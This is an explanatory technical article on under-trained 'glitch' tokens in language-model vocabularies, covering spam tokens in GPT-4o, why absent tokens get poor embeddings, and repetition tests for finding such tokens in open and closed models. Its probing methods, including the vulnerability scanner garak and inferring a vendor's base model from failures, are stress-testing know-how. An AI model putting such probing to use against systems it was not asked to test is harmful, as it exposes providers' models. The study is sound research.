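- A list of solutions for a version of the word game Wordle, sorted by dialect, produced several tokens related to Swiss German, such as "Ostschwizertütsch".

BPE counts how often a pair occurs but ignores how many documents it occurs in, so ten thousand repetitions in one file count as much as one occurrence in each of ten thousand files. A token that comes from a single file is likely to be under-trained, because it loses all its examples if the developers leave that file out when they train the model or a filter removes the file for being repetitive.

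A username in GPT-2's vocabulary need not have been widespread on the web. A few enormous counting threads, or even one badly formatted archive of them, would have been enough to put it there.

### Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI built a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Within days, Chinese speakers noticed that many of its longest Chinese tokens were advertising slogans. Zeyi Yang's MIT Technology Review article, *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites*, reported that only three of the 100 longest were common in everyday conversation. The others related to gambling or pornography, and the longest meant "free Japanese porn video to watch". Land and Bartolo list " 天天中彩票APP", roughly "win the lottery every day app", among the tokens that seem under-trained in GPT-4o.

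Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. Six experts from fields including Chinese linguistics and computer science labelled every token that contains more than two Chinese characters. Some phrases look innocent until one searches for them. For example, "青青草" means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app.

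They counted 773 of the long Chinese tokens (46.6%) as polluted. Of these, 459 relate to gambling and 219 to adult content, which together make up 40.9% of the long Chinese tokens. The other 95 are phrases about unofficial game servers or online video, such as "watch online", and oddities such as "leave something for the master". Calling these 95 polluted is more debatable. All 773 tokens make up about 0.4% of the whole vocabulary.

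Zhang and colleagues then trained a language model to label the tokens in other vocabularies, using search results for each token. The totals in the second column below are calculated from the shares they report.

| Vocabulary | Long Chinese tokens | Polluted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | about 1,660 | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | about 7,000 | 118 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | about 4,800 | 48 | 1.0% |
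| GLM4 | about 7,600 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 10,000 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 | about 104 | 6 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4 | at most about 104 | 0 | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the zero for GPT-4 may indicate clean text. However, Llama 3's vocabulary includes all of GPT-4's and has only about 104 long Chinese tokens, so GPT-4 has few that could be polluted. Comparing GPT-4o with Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek is more informative, because those models have several times as many long Chinese tokens but far fewer polluted ones.

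Spam can also enter through ordinary websites. In mC4, a public collection of web text, Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news page with normal articles in the middle and gambling phrases at the top and bottom. One of those phrases, a token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, appeared 67 times on that page.

### Estimating frequency from the ID

Zhang and colleagues also tried to work out how much spam OpenAI's text contained. In large texts, the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. They assumed a similar relation between the ID *i* of a token and its frequency *F*:

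$$F(i) = e^{a} \times i^{b}$$

*b* is negative, so a token's frequency falls as its ID rises. The researchers built tokenisers on open datasets, counted how often each token occurred, and fitted *a* and *b* to the counts. They fitted a middle line and separate lines for the upper and lower limits because the points scatter widely.

A test of the method used the limits from one dataset to predict the frequencies of polluted tokens in another. At least 96% of the frequencies fell within the limits for three of the four datasets, but only 60% to 69% did for the fourth, Dolma. On mC4, the method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, when the true figure was 2.14%, so it seems accurate enough to tell slight pollution from heavy pollution.

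They then applied it to GPT-4o, using a token that spells a Japanese porn actress's name in Chinese characters. From its ID, 185,946, they estimated that the name makes up 0.000085% of the text and that pages containing it make up about 0.5%. As a check, they mixed such pages into the Pile, an open dataset, at that rate and built a new tokeniser. The name received ID 181,497, close to the real one.

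The match is encouraging, but the 0.5% is a rough guess. Zhang and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of the training data and in another as a share of its Chinese part, which would be much less text. They also acknowledge they cannot check the result against OpenAI's data.

The paper's most striking claim is that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as "您好", a polite "hello". This probably misreads the paper's own formula, which calculates a token's share of the text by multiplying its frequency by its length. The greeting's ID, 188,633, is close to the name's, so the two tokens should have occurred about equally often. But the name has five characters and the greeting has two, so length alone gives a ratio of 2.5. The name may take up more of the text than the greeting, but the IDs don't show that it occurs much more often.

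### What a token proves

If BPE learned a token, its two parts often occurred next to each other in the text used to train the tokeniser. The string may still have appeared in only a few documents, as with StarCoder2. Tokens that developers add by hand, such as Cohere's emoji, may not have been frequent in that text at all.

A token's presence in the vocabulary does not show that the string was in the model's training text. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokeniser, which the GPT-NeoX developers built on the Pile. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX, which was also trained on the Pile, and 178 in OLMo, which was trained on other text.

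It is unclear how much of the spam was in GPT-4o's training data. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model to repeat tokens, it succeeded with 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits these phrases into smaller tokens, repeated all of them. OpenAI may have removed most of the spam after building the tokeniser. Zhang and colleagues think instead that the spam stayed in the pre-training text but was absent from later stages of training. They point out that GPT-4o often answers one polluted phrase with another, as if the two had appeared together in its training text.

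That observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because models may confuse under-trained tokens with one another. Rumbelow and Watkins found that an older OpenAI model answered "SpaceEngineers" when asked to repeat "GoldMagikarp", though the two strings have no obvious connection. But GPT-4o did repeat more than half of the polluted tokens, so it must have learned something about many of them. Outsiders can also investigate using the weights of gpt-oss, which shares GPT-4o's vocabulary.

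## Why a rarely seen token is poorly represented

If a token never occurs in the training text, training barely changes its row in the input table. Training constantly changes the token's row in the output table, but always in the same unhelpful way.

### The input embedding hardly changes

Training measures the error in each prediction and calculates a gradient for every number in the model, which shows how the error would change if that number rose slightly. An algorithm called the optimiser then adjusts each number a little in the direction that reduces the error. The size of the adjustment depends on a setting called the learning rate, written η.

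The input embedding *e* of token *t* affects the predictions only at positions where *t* occurs in the text. Its gradient is therefore a sum over those positions:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t} = \sum_{k\,:\,x_k = t} \delta_k$$

Here *L* is the error, *x* with index *k* is the token at position *k*, and δ is the gradient that reaches that position from the layers above. If *t* doesn't occur in a batch of text, the sum has no terms and its gradient is zero, so a token that never occurs has a zero gradient at every step.

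Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. The usual version multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the decay. After *n* steps, the embedding of an absent token is

$$e_t^{(n)} = (1-\eta\lambda)^n \, e_t^{(0)}$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shortens the vector by 0.003%. After 100,000 steps, about 5% of its length remains. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so more of the length remains. If the rate falls steadily to zero, about 22% is left.

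Land and Bartolo found differences between models that fit this derivation:

| Model | Weight decay on input embeddings | Embeddings of under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo v1 | None | Not near zero |
| GPT-NeoX, Pythia | Only on rows used in the current step | Low, but not near zero |
| OLMo v1.7 | On all rows | Near zero |

They worked out the reason for the exceptions after noticing them, so it was not a prediction. Still, the pattern would be hard to explain if absent tokens received substantial gradients.

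A vector that has shrunk to 5% of its length still points in its original direction. Random vectors with thousands of numbers point in clearly different directions, so the row may still distinguish the token from others. But the layers above have had no training examples that would teach them to use this information.

Seeing a token once in training does little to improve its embedding. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that the squared gradients of a token seen once add up to at most a hundred-thousandth of those of a token seen about a million times. This estimate is mainly the ratio of the two counts, multiplied by an assumed factor of ten for differences in gradient size. It overstates how much further the common token's embedding moves, because most developers use Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient.

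*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) gives the update rule for the Adam optimizer. Under this rule, with common settings and a learning rate of 0.0003, one isolated occurrence of a token moves each number in its embedding by about 0.0018 in total. These numbers often start with a typical size of about 0.02, so the token's vector changes by less than a tenth.

### The output embedding is pushed away

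The output embedding of an absent token does receive gradients, because the model scores every token in the vocabulary at every position. The error for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Differentiating it with respect to the score of token *i* gives a simple result:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

The target *y* is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. Since the score is the product of the output embedding *u* and the internal state *h*, the gradient for the embedding is

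$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

and a step of plain gradient descent is

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i - \eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h$$

The bracket is negative for the correct token, so that token's embedding moves towards *h*. All other embeddings move away from *h*. In the earlier invented example, if the training text continued with "disperse", the bracket would be 0.876 for "distribute", −0.882 for "disperse" and 0.006 for " SolidGoldMagikarp". The embedding of "distribute" would move strongly away from *h*, and that of " SolidGoldMagikarp" only slightly.

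An absent token is never the correct next token, so its *y* is always 0 and every training step subtracts a small multiple of the current *h* from its output vector. The update depends on which token it is only through the probability *p*. Two absent tokens with similar probabilities therefore receive almost the same updates throughout training.

These small pushes add up because the internal states don't point evenly in all directions. *Evade the Trap of Mediocrity* (2022) presents evidence that the states share a direction along which frequent tokens get positive scores. Subtracting many such states moves absent tokens the opposite way. Land and Bartolo suggest that this gives the model a reliable way to assign very low scores to tokens that are never correct, though they call their account of the training process a working hypothesis.

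The drift also shows up early in training. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) describes a model trained from scratch on Wikipedia text, in which the embeddings of the rarest fifth of the vocabulary separated from the rest first, and those of more common tokens then began to follow. The paper proposes that the rare tokens caused the more common ones to drift, but the order of events alone doesn't prove it.

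Under plain gradient descent, the push weakens as the token's probability falls, because *p* appears in the formula. Adam largely cancels this effect by dividing the small gradient by its recent size. Kar tested several optimisers on a small artificial language with 4,096 vocabulary entries, half of which never occurred. After training, the typical probability of an unused entry was about one in 730,000 with gradient descent and one in 800 billion with Adam. Adding weight decay to Adam raised the probability to about one in 800 million.

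Kar also found a bias against tokens that occur only rarely. Just after a rare token appears, Adam's running average of gradient size is high, which limits the upward correction. The average falls while the token is absent, so the downward pushes become relatively stronger. In the small model, with an average covering about 20 steps, tokens expected less than once in 20 batches received about a fifteenth of the probability their frequency justified. Lengthening the average to about 1,000 steps almost removed the bias.

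Kar leaves open whether this matters in large models. If each step covers four million tokens, an entry seen once in 20 steps appears once in 80 million tokens. The effect would therefore apply only to very rare entries, but those are the ones that cause the failures discussed here.

### What changes with tied embeddings

When the input and output embeddings share one table, a token absent from the training data still gets no gradient from its use as input. But its row receives all the output embedding's updates, so it doesn't stay at its starting value or simply shrink. If the token later appears in a prompt, the layers receive a vector that training has adjusted only to make the token a less likely output. Training has moved the rows of other absent tokens in the same direction, which makes these tokens harder to distinguish as inputs too.

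Output gradients also strongly influence ordinary tokens. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares two training runs of a small OLMo model, one with tied embeddings and one with separate input and output tables. After alignment, the tied table had an average similarity of 0.719 to the output table and 0.525 to the input table, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The paper attributes this to output gradients, which dominate early in training and are the only gradients received by a token absent from the training data.

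Kar describes another side effect, Adam's tendency to shift all output embeddings in a common direction. With separate input and output embedding tables and no weight decay, this doesn't affect the predictions, because every score changes by the same amount and the softmax cancels the change. With tied embeddings, the shift also moves every input vector.

Both designs are still in use. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 tie their embeddings, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 do not. The smaller Qwen3 models do tie them, so two models from the same family may need different checks.

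### Why the model cannot copy the token

Copying relies on attention, the part of the model that moves information between positions. Each attention unit, called a head, gives every earlier position a weight and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current internal state. Induction heads are especially useful for repetition. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, as *anomalous tokens might disproportionately affect complex*, a college project, explains.

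Suppose a prompt contains a username in quotation marks, and the model's answer has just opened a new quotation mark. Copying then takes three steps:

1. An earlier head adds information about the preceding token to each position. The username's position now contains a record that a quotation mark came before it.
2. At the new quotation mark, the induction head looks for a position with that record and gives the username's position a high weight.
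3. The head transfers information about the username to the current internal state, in a form that should raise the username's score.

A simplified formula with a single head shows where this goes wrong:

$$z_i = u_i \cdot h_0 + a\,(u_i \cdot M e_i)$$

*h*₀ is the internal state without the head's contribution, *a* is the attention weight, and *M* is a matrix that turns the input embedding into a signal for the output. The first product is the token's score before copying, and the second is the amount that copying adds.

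For common tokens, training has adjusted *M* so that the signal matches the token's output embedding. It has not done this for an absent token, because the model never had to copy that token in the training text, so the boost is weak. The token's score before copying is also very low, because training has pushed its output embedding away from typical internal states.

In the following invented example, the best competing token has a score of 4:

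| Case | Before copying | Boost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-trained username | −2 | 12 | 10 |
| Absent username | −15 | 1 | −14 |
| Absent username, boost repaired | −15 | 12 | −3 |
| Absent username, starting score repaired | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Only the well-trained username wins. Repairing one of the faults isn't enough here, although a strong boost might overcome a milder penalty.

The head may still find the right position, because step 2 depends on the quotation mark and not on the username. But when a name consists of several tokens, the model must also find the earlier occurrence of each token it has just written, to identify the token that followed. If one of them is under-trained and its input vector resembles those of other absent tokens, this match becomes unreliable, so the model can also get the rest of the name wrong.

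The model could avoid the bad output embedding by writing the username in smaller, common pieces, but it has had little or no chance to learn how the token is spelled.

This account of copying is mostly inferred from how the model's parts work. The college project tried to test how odd tokens affect simple repetition, but its author withdrew the main claim after finding that the code had used ordinary tokens by mistake. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,425 tokens that Llama 2 7B Chat failed to repeat when given a single prompt with the same number that it repeated correctly. Attention weights differed between the groups, particularly in the later layers.

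The difference is consistent with a copying problem but doesn't show which step failed. Most of those tokens are probably not severely under-trained, since Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 such tokens in the basic version of the model.

Better evidence exists for the output fault on its own, in Jamba's start-of-text marker, which the model reads constantly but almost never predicts.

### Models that share a tokeniser

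If a token fails because it was rare in the training text, the same token should work in a model trained on text that contains it. Models with a common tokeniser make it possible to check this. Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and confirmed these numbers of under-trained tokens:

| Tokeniser | Model | Embeddings | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | Tied | 49 | 999 |
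| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Tied | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | Separate | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | Separate | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | Separate | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | Separate | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | Separate | 178 | 993 |

The comparison between GPT-NeoX and OLMo is more convincing. Both have separate embedding tables, but OLMo, which unlike GPT-NeoX was not trained on the tokeniser's dataset, has about 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens.

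GPT-J has three times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", which Land and Bartolo did not confirm in GPT-2. But the two models differ in more than their training text. Unlike GPT-J, GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo also had to use different measures to select tokens for testing.

The number of confirmed under-trained tokens can vary even between closely related models. Gemma 2B has 3,161 and Gemma 7B has 800, although they share a vocabulary. A threefold difference between GPT-2 XL and GPT-J is therefore weak evidence by itself.

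A repetition experiment in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* strengthens the case. Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models examples of correct copying, then asked them to repeat 85 odd tokens, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings.

| Model | Odd tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
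| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-J, which is about four times the size of GPT-2 XL, copied all the ordinary words and nonsense strings correctly but did much worse on the odd tokens, so a general weakness at copying can't explain the result. The nonsense strings also show that the model can copy an unfamiliar string, because a tokeniser can usually split random letters and digits into short pieces that the model has seen many times.

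### Where the odd tokens lie

Rumbelow and Watkins also measured each embedding's distance from the average of all the embeddings in its table. In GPT-J, this distance averaged 1.003, but it was only 0.063 for " SolidGoldMagikarp". " attRot", " Adinida" and "GoldMagikarp" were almost exactly as close to the average, so any two of these four tokens must be less than 0.13 apart.

Their list of the 19 tokens nearest the centre includes ten that cannot be displayed as text. Their IDs show that all ten are among the tokens for the thirteen byte values that UTF-8 never uses, so their embeddings show what an absent token looks like in GPT-J. The username's embedding lies right among them, which is better evidence than the username's odd appearance that the token was absent or extremely rare in the training data.

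Under-trained tokens are not always near the centre, however. In GPT-2 small, " TheNitrome" was among the nearest tokens, at a distance of 1.54 against an average of 3.39. In GPT-2 XL it was among the farthest, at 3.32 against an average of 1.84, and the nearest tokens were common words such as " It" and " That". In both models, some unused bytes were about as far from the centre as " TheNitrome".

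Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that different starting values might explain the reversal. That would make sense if GPT-2 had a separate input table, but it uses the same embeddings for input and output, so they also receive output gradients. The drift explains why absent tokens end up together, but not why their group lies near the centre in one GPT-2 model and far from it in another.

A token near the centre could be impossible to choose. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with the output embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and a fourth at (0, 0). For an internal state (*a*, *b*), the first three scores are *a*, *b* and −*a* − *b*. These add up to zero, so at least one is zero or higher. The fourth token always scores zero, so it can never beat all the others. The same holds for any token whose embedding is a weighted average of others, because its score is the same weighted average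 of their scores and can't be higher than the highest of them.

*explaining solidgoldmagikarp by looking at it from random* describes a test of this idea on GPT-2's vocabulary. The experimenter drew three million random directions, treated each as an internal state and recorded which token scored highest. There were 510 tokens that never scored highest, and 85 of them, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", were on Rumbelow and Watkins' list of 133 especially strange tokens. Chance alone would have put only one or two of the listed tokens among the 510. In a control with random embeddings, every token scored highest at least 16 times.

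The result shows that many odd tokens have unusual positions, but it doesn't prove that they can never win. Three million directions cover very little of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a token might win for a narrow range of states that the experiment missed. The other 48 tokens on the list did win at least once. The result also applies to a model's answers only if the model uses these embeddings for output.

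Real internal states aren't random either. In the experiment, a token far from the centre, as in GPT-2 XL, could score highest when a random state pointed towards it. But if the model's actual states nearly always point away from the token, the model would almost never produce it. An absent token can therefore be very hard to produce whether it lies inside the cloud of embeddings or far outside it.

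### What remains unexplained

Rarity explains why a model fails to output the correct token, but not which wrong token it outputs instead. If tokens absent from the training data all had the same input vector, a model should give the same answer for all of them in the same prompt. ChatGPT instead answered "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan". Small differences between the vectors, from their starting values or from a few occurrences in training, may be enough to produce different answers. Layers in these models rescale the vectors they receive, which could amplify these differences.

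Related models give similar wrong answers. A post archived in *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* reports that code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, often answered "distribute" or "disperse", as did several instruction-following models in the GPT-3.5 family. Instruction models outside the family behaved differently. The poster had used such answers to work out which instruction model came from which base model. The shared answers suggest that pre-training largely fixes the wrong answer and that later training leaves the token mostly untouched, but they don't explain why the word is "distribute".

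More strangely, one GPT-3 model often answered prompts containing odd tokens with " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer". Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that it appeared in about 15% of many thousands of answers. Similar input vectors could lead to a common default answer, but the model can repeat " newcom" itself normally. GPT-2 and GPT-J did not show this pattern, and Rumbelow and Watkins could not look for the cause in the GPT-3 model's embeddings because they were not public.

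Some tokens fail even though they are not rare. *Glitch Token Catalog* lists ".[" as a glitch token, but it occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 OpenWebText files. File counts don't show how often a token occurs, but one found in nearly all the files can't be close to absent. Most examples come from Wikipedia, where a numbered reference follows a full stop. The model may have learned to write ".[" at the end of a sentence and almost nowhere else, which would make a request to repeat it alone unusual.

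Some tokens, such as "bsite" and "ignty", are fragments that normally occur only inside longer words. Rumbelow and Watkins put 241 tokens in a separate group because ChatGPT and a GPT-3 model could produce them, but not easily on their own. Training could give a fragment useful embeddings while also leading the model to assign it a very low probability after a quotation mark or a space, where it almost never appears. More training text of the same kind would not make the fragment easier to produce on its own.

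Conversely, a token that never appears in OpenWebText may still have been trained. One example is "cffffcc", part of a colour code in the game World of Warcraft. *Glitch Token Catalog* reports that GPT-2, when prompted with this token, usually continued with "00", which completes the code, and then with text that resembled game commands. GPT-2 must have learned this from its real training text.

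## Testing whether a model can repeat a string

A rare token with a poor embedding is only a candidate under-trained token until a model fails to copy it. The usual check is a repetition test, which prompts the model to repeat the string and compares its output with the original. A careless prompt can hide a real failure or produce a false one.

### How to run the test

1. Write down the exact string, with any leading space, and put it between clear marks such as quotation marks.
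2. Encode the whole prompt and check that it contains the suspect token's ID.
3. Prepare several wordings of the request.
4. Use greedy decoding, leave room for a full answer, and run each prompt more than once.
5. Compare the copy in the answer with the original, byte for byte.
6. Put some control strings through the same prompts.

The second step is easy to forget, but it matters because, with GPT-2's tokeniser, a prompt such as "Repeat the string: gold" tests the entry for " gold", with a leading space, and not the one for "gold".

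Repeated runs are necessary because greedy decoding does not always give the same answer. For this reason, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran every experiment in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* five times at temperature 0.

A scoring program that only checks whether the answer contains the string would pass a model that turns "ignty" into "sovereignty". Requiring an exact match can also mislead. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a leading space after a quotation mark, even for normal tokens, so it is better to record a missing space separately than to count it as a failure.

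The controls show whether a failure belongs to the token or to the request:

| Control | Example | What a correct copy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No leading space | "SolidGoldMagikarp" | The failure depends on the token, not on the name |
| One letter changed | " SolidGoldMagikarq" | The model can copy unfamiliar strings of this kind |
| Spelled out | "S-o-l-i-d-G-o-l-d" and so on, with a request to join the letters | The model can write the name if it receives the letters |
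| An ordinary rare word | " chrysanthemum" | The prompt works |

*AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) gives an example of the first control in reverse. GPT-4's vocabulary has a single token for "atrigesimal", which the model could not repeat. With a space in front, the string becomes three other tokens, and the model could repeat it.

How the tokeniser splits each control also needs checking. Without its leading space, "SolidGoldMagikarp" still contains the token "GoldMagikarp", which is on Rumbelow and Watkins' list of odd tokens. If a model fails both with and without the space, the cause may still be the tokens rather than the name itself, so the version with one changed letter is a better comparison.

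### The first test of a whole vocabulary

Rumbelow and Watkins began by asking ChatGPT about single tokens, but they could not set its temperature, and OpenAI kept changing the model. They switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, and set the temperature to 0. They wrote twelve versions of the request "Please can you repeat back the string '<token string>' to me?"

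They then tested this model on all 50,257 tokens, using the same style of prompt. A program compared each answer with the token, ignoring quotation marks and capital letters. The model repeated the vast majority, sometimes with hyphens between the letters, which left a few thousand suspected failures. Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat these in lists of 50, as accurately as possible. That left 374 tokens, or 0.7% of the vocabulary.

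They called about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones are mostly word pieces. ChatGPT repeated "ignty" as "sovereignty", "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics". These answers are wrong, but the model must have recognised the pieces to complete the right words. By contrast, the answer "distribute" gives no sign that a model has recognised " SolidGoldMagikarp".

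ChatGPT received only the tokens that the other model had already failed to repeat, so the procedure would miss any token that ChatGPT alone could not repeat. It also ignored errors in capitalisation, which could break a password or a variable name. Whether a token counted as weird or confused was a matter of judgement. Rumbelow and Watkins acknowledge that odd tokens do not form a clearly defined category, and their list of weird ones later grew from 133 to 141.

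### What the wrong answers look like

These are some of the answers they collected. All come from davinci-instruct-beta except the last, which is from ChatGPT:

| Kind of answer | Token | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Several | "I can't hear you." |
| An unrelated word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Another odd token | "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" |
| A similar or misspelt word | "InstoreAndOnline" | "Institute", "Instict" |
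| A wrong spelling, letter by letter | "SpaceEngineers" | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" |
| An insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Stalling | " Smartstocks" | Nothing after the opening quotation mark |

The insults attracted attention, but Rumbelow and Watkins picked these answers as examples and did not count how often each kind occurred. ChatGPT normally stalled on most of the odd tokens. Its answers also changed over time. When asked to repeat " Smartstocks", it at first answered "Followers", a couple of weeks later it answered "406", and later still it stalled. A record of a failure should therefore include the date and the model version.

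Answers could also vary between runs at temperature 0. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked for " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta replied "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. A second attempt with "StreamerBot" often produced an evasive answer instead of the insult.

Their explanation, that rounding errors decide between nearly equal scores, is a guess. They did not measure the scores, so they don't know whether the leading candidates were almost tied. People with inside knowledge of GPT told them that such errors were real but rare.

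For the odd token " Dragonbound", all twelve wordings produced "Deity". Only one other token gave such consistent results, but a tester who identifies glitch tokens by their varying answers would miss some of the clearest cases.

Small slips in the prompt can also change the reply. One of the stranger replies, roughly "I am the great 'Dragonbound'!", came from a prompt with a stray quotation mark. Without the mark, the answer was much duller. The exact text of every prompt is therefore worth saving, not just the token.

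### Sorting the failures

Li and colleagues were the first to survey these failures systematically. They tested seven models: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. These models use three vocabularies with a total of 182,517 tokens, of which they identified 7,895 as glitch tokens.

In the tests, the model had to repeat the token, spell it with hyphens between the characters, and give its length. Each prompt included three worked examples and the beginning of the answer, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string:". This makes the model less likely to refuse or misinterpret the task. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks.

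Three of the researchers sorted the wrong answers into five kinds. The shares below are for failures on the repetition task:

| Kind of answer | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 53.2% | 72.4% | 29.7% |
| Repeats the question or asks for the string | 24.4% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Spelling mistake | 12.8% | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| Unrelated or wrongly related text | 9.7% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
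| Says it cannot do the task | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

Less than 1% of GPT-4's errors in this test are the famous kind, in which the model replaces one word with another. Most involve strings of symbols. Li and colleagues call tokens without letters "random characters". For example, GPT-4 may repeat a run of brackets and quotation marks as a different run. These errors are easy to overlook in conversation but can break program code.

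The last kind probably has a different cause. Their example, GPT-4 declining to repeat "retard", looks like a result of safety training rather than a poor embedding.

They also sorted the tokens by appearance: ordinary words joined together, such as "ByPrimaryKey"; letters that form no word; symbols only; letters mixed with symbols; and tokens containing characters outside basic English text, such as "réalis". Symbol-only tokens make up 47.6% of GPT-4's glitch tokens but 5.0% of Llama 2 7B's. Tokens with characters such as "é" make up 45.6% of Llama 2 7B's. These categories help a tester choose varied examples, but they don't explain why a token fails.

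Several of their results suggest that many of the 7,895 tokens are not rare. The tokens that Llama 2 7B failed make up 4.2% of the text in Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers. When asked to spell "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", Vicuna wrote "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n". This token is unlikely to have been rare in the model's training data.

The overlap between models supports the same conclusion. The two Llama 2 models share a vocabulary and, according to Li and colleagues, their training data, but they have only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, about a third of the total for the pair. If rarity in the training text were the main cause, the two lists should match much better. Some of the difference must come from the models' general ability or from chance.

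### Models behind an interface

Users of a closed model cannot inspect its embeddings, but they can send it text and read the answer. Testing a whole vocabulary this way is slow, so it helps to begin with a short list of tokens that are likely to fail.

Candidate tokens can come from an open model with the same vocabulary. Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 both include GPT-4's tokens, so Land and Bartolo took tokens that had failed in such models and tried them on OpenAI's. These included " ForCanBeConverted", "$PostalCodesNL" and "useRalative". All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them, either producing different strings or repeating themselves endlessly.

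A published tokeniser can be enough to find these tokens, even when the model itself is not open. Land and Bartolo searched Claude 2's tokeniser for long tokens inside even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum", because these are likely to be intermediate fragments. Claude 2.1 failed on some of them. None caused trouble in the Claude 3 models, which fits Anthropic's note that the old tokeniser does not describe those models. In GPT-4o's published vocabulary, they found the Chinese advertising slogans and a single Chinese character that seemed to make the model end its answer.

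The same test can reveal which tokeniser a company has used. Mistral did not always publish the tokenisers for the models it sold through its interface. A leaked early version suggested that its "medium" model came from Llama 2 70B, and the model on sale indeed failed on strings typically under-trained in Llama 2. Mistral's "large" model failed on tokens from the company's smaller models instead.

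Land and Bartolo test suspect tokens with a prompt that asks for help with Python code. The prompt presents the tokens as a list of passwords and tells the model to put each on its own line without changing any of them, "no matter how strange". Sometimes a label comes before the token so that the password does not start with a space, which the model might drop. Land and Bartolo found that this format produced fewer false alarms than others. They report examples of failures rather than rates, so the results show that these models had the problem but not how widespread it was.

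Users had also searched for such tokens by hand. Fell (2023), in *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens*, sorted the results into four categories. Answers varied most for the "polysemantic" category, which included " ForCanBeConverted".

A ready-made repetition test needs a list of tokens that suits the model being tested. The program garak, which checks language models for weaknesses, includes a repetition test with the tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins published, which come from GPT-2's vocabulary. A different tokeniser will split most of these into ordinary pieces, so a model that uses it will pass without being tested on the odd tokens in its own vocabulary.

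### Looking for uncertainty in GPT-4

Waligóra's method, AnomaLLMy, does not need a list of suspect tokens. It uses a feature of OpenAI's interface that returns the five most likely next tokens with their probabilities. Waligóra sent GPT-4 every token in its vocabulary with the instruction "Repeat user message exactly" and looked at the first token of each answer.

GPT-4 was usually very sure of itself. On average, its first choice had a probability of 97.85%. Waligóra marked a token as suspicious if any of three things was true:

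- The probabilities of the top five tokens were widely spread, with an entropy above 1.0.
- Tokens outside the top five had a combined probability above 10%.
- The first choice led the second by less than 50 percentage points.

Entropy measures how evenly probability is divided:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \log p_i$$

It is zero if one token has all the probability and grows as the probability is spread more evenly across tokens. The average in this scan was about 0.07, so 1.0 is far above normal.

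The scan produced 1,621 suspect tokens. Waligóra tested GPT-4 on each one ten more times at temperature 1, ignoring differences in spaces and capital letters. The model made at least one mistake on 478 tokens, and on 413 of these it was wrong more often than right. The other 1,143 were false alarms. In many of these, the model had merely been uncertain between versions of the same word, such as "Close" and "CLOSE". The whole search took about 20 hours and cost $24.39.

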